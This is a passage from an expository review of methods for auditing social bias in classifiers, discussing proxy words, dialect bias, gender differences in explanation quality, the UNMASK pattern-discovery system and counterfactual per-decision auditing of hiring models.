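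Neither study tested text. Text may be easier in one respect, because a person can read a high-scoring word they did not expect, as Sundararajan and colleagues did with "charles". False alarms probably carry over to text, since Kamp and colleagues found that some methods favour certain positions even when there is nothing to learn.

### Words that stand in for a group

A classifier can stop relying on "Muslim" but still rely on words associated with it. *Discovering and Mitigating Indirect Bias in Attention-Based Model Explanations* illustrates this with the sentence "people who bomb are not always the follower of quran". In its example, a classifier trained not to rely on "Muslim" still labels the sentence as hate speech and puts much of its attention on "quran". An unbiased classifier would attend to "not" and "always".

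The paper separates two kinds of bias. Let $T_y$ be the tokens that matter most to the classifier's decision, $s$ the sensitive token, and $T_s$ the other tokens that reveal the group. Then

$$\text{direct bias: } s \in T_y \qquad\qquad \text{indirect bias: } T_s \cap T_y \neq \emptyset$$

Nobody has a list of $T_s$, so the researchers train a second model to predict the group from the text. They add up each token's attention weights over all layers and heads in both models, take the top $k$ percent of tokens from each, and divide the number of shared tokens by the number that appear in either set. Repeating this for different values of $k$ gives a curve, and the area under it is their measure of indirect bias. (The printed formula adds up the weights in each token's own row, which always sum to 1. Every token in BERT would then score 144, so the code presumably adds up columns.)

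Suppose the top three of the ten words above are "bomb", "follower" and "quran" for the hate speech classifier, and "the", "follower" and "quran" for the religion model. The two sets share two of their four distinct words, an overlap of 0.5. Two random sets of three from the same ten words would overlap by 0.2 on average.

An overlap above chance doesn't establish bias. BERT models tend to attend heavily to separators and punctuation regardless of the task, so two of them will share some top tokens for that reason alone. Training a third model on an unrelated label would show how much overlap to expect. Some overlap is also legitimate, because real hate speech against Muslims often mentions their religion. The method's main advantage is that it can suggest proxy words nobody listed.

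Balkır and colleagues object more broadly to checking only explicit group words. A model does best on such a check if it is "colourblind", meaning that it ignores those words wherever they appear. They suspect that this has the same flaws as the much-criticised idea that a system is fair if it never receives the protected attribute. For example, Brandl and colleagues' biography classifier had the largest gender gap even though its input had neutral pronouns and no names.

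Incomplete word lists can still miss bias, despite the success of Wang and colleagues' five-pronoun list. That result shows only that a few words can stand in for others on the researchers' full list of gender words. The researchers used the full list both to choose the comments and to make the swaps, so a bias that runs through unlisted words would affect neither side of the comparison.

For example, a filter might give "Muslims read the quran" a toxicity of 0.70, "Christians read the quran" 0.68 and "Christians read the bible" 0.10. Swapping only the group word gives an individual unfairness of 0.02, although the filter treats the two religions very differently. The pronoun result is still useful to an auditor worried about having missed "aunt" or "actress". There is no similar check for race or religion, where proxies such as place names and religious terms may matter more.

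### Dialect

Unlike the biases above, dialect bias may leave no particular word to find. According to Wang and colleagues' review, Sap and colleagues (2019) showed systematic prejudice against African American English in hate speech detection. This bias concerns who seems to have written a comment, not whom it mentions, so it can affect even a harmless comment about the weather.

Suppose a comment has ten small features of a dialect, such as spellings and verb forms, and each adds 0.3 to the classifier's total. Without them the total would be −1.5, a toxicity of 0.18. With all ten it is 1.5, a toxicity of 0.82. Removing any one feature lowers the toxicity by only 0.05, so occlusion gives no word a high score, and integrated gradients divide the 0.64 increase into ten shares of about 0.06. Both methods are correct about the individual words, but an auditor would find no single word suspicious.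 Sensitive token reliance is undefined here because the comment contains no sensitive token.

A word swap can't reveal this bias either. The auditor would have to rewrite the whole comment in another dialect without changing its meaning, or compare error rates between dialects. Comparing error rates requires knowing each comment's dialect. Balkır and colleagues explain that researchers could study African American English because there was already a tool for recognising it, built by matching tweet locations with US census data on race. They also warn that guessing people's social attributes from their writing raises privacy concerns.

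People can misread a dialect bias even when it shows up as a high score on one word. Balkır and colleagues describe a filter that wrongly flags reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves. The explanation highlights the slur, and a reviewer who doesn't know this usage will probably think the filter was right. Wang and colleagues left out comments with slurs, so their results for occlusion and L2 scores don't cover this case.

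Other biases involve no particular words. Balkır and colleagues cite evidence that differential privacy, a way of training that protects the privacy of people in the data, reduces accuracy more for underrepresented groups. Finding the cause would require examining how developers trained the model.

### From one explanation to the whole model

Suppose an auditor uses token scores to find that a filter flagged a harmless comment because of the word "Muslims", and the scores are faithful to the model. The auditor has found one mistake, but to say that the filter is biased against Muslims, they also need to know how often this happens, in what kinds of comments, and whether it happens less with other groups.

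Balkır and colleagues identify two obstacles. The first is that attribution methods explain one text at a time, so the auditor has to choose the texts. This usually means deciding in advance which bias to look for. Choosing at random avoids that but easily misses rare problems. If a bias affects 1% of comments, an auditor who reads 20 random explanations has an 82% chance of seeing no example of it. Reading about 300 lowers that chance to 5%, but the auditor still has to recognise the example.

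Another concern is that even a real finding may not generalise. A developer who wants to fix a comment filter needs to know whether it reacts to "Muslims" everywhere, only in short comments, or only near words about violence. A single comment with "Muslims" highlighted is consistent with all three. Averaging scores over many comments helps only if the average corresponds to something that affects people, and in Wang and colleagues' tests, average reliance did not predict disparities between groups.

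Some methods produce explanations that specify which other texts they apply to. Anchors, for example, looks for a set of words that is enough to produce the same prediction in nearly all similar texts. An auditor can check a rule such as "comments with 'Muslims' and 'live' are flagged 95% of the time" on new comments, but can't do the same with a score of 0.4 on "Muslims" in a single comment.

Researchers have rarely taken this step. Balkır and colleagues searched a large archive of language-processing papers for work that used explanation methods to study social or political bias. They found only a handful, and all but one used explanations just to illustrate a bias with a few examples.

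### Explanations that work better for one gender

Generalising is even harder if explanations are more reliable for some groups than for others. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) tested this for gender in *Gender Bias in Explainability*. They used six methods: the gradient, integrated gradients, versions of both multiplied by the input, LIME and SHAP. They did not test attention. Their five models were BERT, a smaller and a larger relative of it, a version trained to reduce gender bias, and GPT-2.

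The study used seven measures of explanation quality. Four measured faithfulness: comprehensiveness, sufficiency, and a "soft" version of each that partly blanks tokens instead of deleting them. Two measured how concentrated the scores were on a few words, and one measured how much a slight change to the input changed the explanation. For each combination of model, dataset, method and measure, the study tested whether the results differed between male and female texts.

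Of 5,040 such comparisons, counting repeated runs, 72% showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 5% expected by chance. In 55%, the difference was also at least 0.2 standard deviations, conventionally considered a small effect. Across methods, this share ranged from 49% for integrated gradients to 60% for integrated gradients multiplied by the input.

Dhaini and colleagues also trained BERT and GPT-2 from scratch on balanced pairs of sentences that differed only in gendered words. They still found a significant difference in more than 80% of their comparisons and concluded that the explanation methods themselves contribute to the disparity.

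I think this conclusion goes too far. The classifier's task on the sentence pairs, which come from Wilming and colleagues' benchmark, was to identify the gender. Since the two classes were "male" and "female", any difference between explanations of the two classes would count as a gender disparity. English pronouns also don't match one to one, since "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his". The direction of the faithfulness differences often depended more on the model than on the explanation method.

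The most relevant evidence for an audit comes from a dataset of short descriptions of criminal defendants, where the task was to predict whether they would reoffend, not their gender. On ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency, 63% of comparisons showed a difference between male and female defendants, compared with under 40% on the soft versions. The two groups also differed in other ways, so gender may not explain all of the difference.

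If toxicity filters have similar differences, a single cut-off for reliance could catch most unfair predictions about men but miss many about women. Wang and colleagues' averaged correlations would not show this, because a correlation of 0.8 for one group and 0.4 for another would average to 0.6.

### Proposing patterns and editing them out

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searches for suspicious patterns automatically and tests each one on the classifier, instead of relying on token scores. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a small piece of code that returns true or false for any text. The system keeps a pattern only if it is associated with the same label in two separate parts of the data. It then checks whether the classifier wrongly predicts that label more often when the pattern is present.

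The last step is an intervention. One language model removes the pattern from a text with as few changes as possible. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the meaning relevant to the label is the same. If $x$ is the original, $x'$ the edited text and $y$ the associated label, the effect is

$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x') - p(y \mid x)$$

If removing a religious term lowered the probability of "toxic" from 0.90 to 0.75, $\Delta p$ would be −0.15. The system confirms a pattern if the average effect is negative, statistically significant and larger in magnitude than a set minimum.

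This step matters because the classifier may not use every pattern in the data. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, ten patterns passed the statistical tests. The edits confirmed nine of them for BERT but only six for RoBERTa. One pattern with a very strong association in the data had no confirmed effect on either model.

On Civil Comments, the system also found ten patterns. Six contained identity words and covered six of the eight groups that human annotators had labelled, missing "male" and "female". The other patterns included derogatory language, interjections and frequent use of "you", which a list of identity words would not contain. By contrast, the ten words most associated with toxicity were all insults and covered none of the eight groups.

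The edits confirmed all ten patterns on both BERT and RoBERTa, but when a comment contained several patterns, the edits removed them together. Edits that removed one pattern and left the others confirmed nine of the ten on BERT.

Ravuru and Srivastava then retrained only BERT's final layer on data balanced for these nine patterns. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of group and label rose from 59% to 72%, about the same as the 70% that earlier researchers had achieved with human group labels. With another training method, using the patterns instead of the list of insults made the classifier more accurate on harmless comments about each of the eight groups but less accurate on toxic ones. A developer who checked only false positives would miss the drop in accuracy on toxic comments.

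Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the system can't find biases of topic or style that can't be written as a simple rule, which probably include much of dialect bias. It also discards patterns that aren't associated with a label in the training data, so it could miss a prejudice that BERT learned earlier from general text, which might be why it missed gender. Like occlusion, its edits remove a group word instead of swapping it, so a confirmed pattern doesn't show that the classifier treats groups unequally.

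### Changing the attribute in a hiring decision

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, compares attribution with direct intervention. The data are tables, not text: census records, with high income standing in for a successful job application, and records of criminal defendants. The audited models are logistic regressions. For each person, the audit calculates

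$$\Delta(x) = s(x) - s(x_0)$$

where $s$ is the model's score and $x_0$ is the same record with protected attributes such as sex, race and age group set to the values of the favoured groups. If $x$ and $x_0$ fall on different sides of the threshold, the protected attributes changed the decision.

On the census data, they changed 8% of decisions. Barach tested how well different measures ranked these decisions above the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The size of $\Delta$ scored 0.963, and distance from the threshold scored 0.883. The protected attributes' share of the total attribution scored 0.265, much worse than chance.

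The protected attributes' share of total attribution fails because it ignores how close a decision is to the threshold. In one case from the paper, a candidate scored 28 but would have scored 66 with the protected attributes changed, which turns a rejection into an acceptance. If the same attributes had the same effect inside the model for a candidate who scored 2, the score would rise only to about 9 and the candidate would still be rejected. The share may even be smaller for candidates near the threshold, whose decisions are easiest to change. Few people in this dataset succeed, so those candidates probably have unusually strong qualifications, which increase the total attribution and so reduce the protected share.

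Barach concludes that any measure based only on attribution size can rank decisions incorrectly. The experiment tested only the share, so it doesn't show that unnormalised scores would do as badly. The itemised explanation was also incomplete. For the candidate who scored 28, the three protected attributes contributed −9.8, −7.2 and −4.5 points, which account for only 21.5 of the 38 points lost.

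The 0.963 is less impressive than it looks because calculating $\Delta$ requires both scores, and anyone who has both already knows whether the decision changed. $\Delta$ is useful mainly for ranking cases for review. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest $\Delta$ found 55% of the candidates who had lost a positive decision because of the protected attributes, compared with 6% for a random selection.

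Even intervening directly on the protected attributes missed bias that came through proxies. In the census data, women's success rate under the model was 0.08 times men's. Reversing every decision that the protected attributes had changed raised this ratio to 0.45, far below the 0.80 threshold that US regulators use as a rule of thumb. Barach attributes the remaining gap to education and working hours, which are correlated with sex but were treated by the audit as legitimate qualifications.
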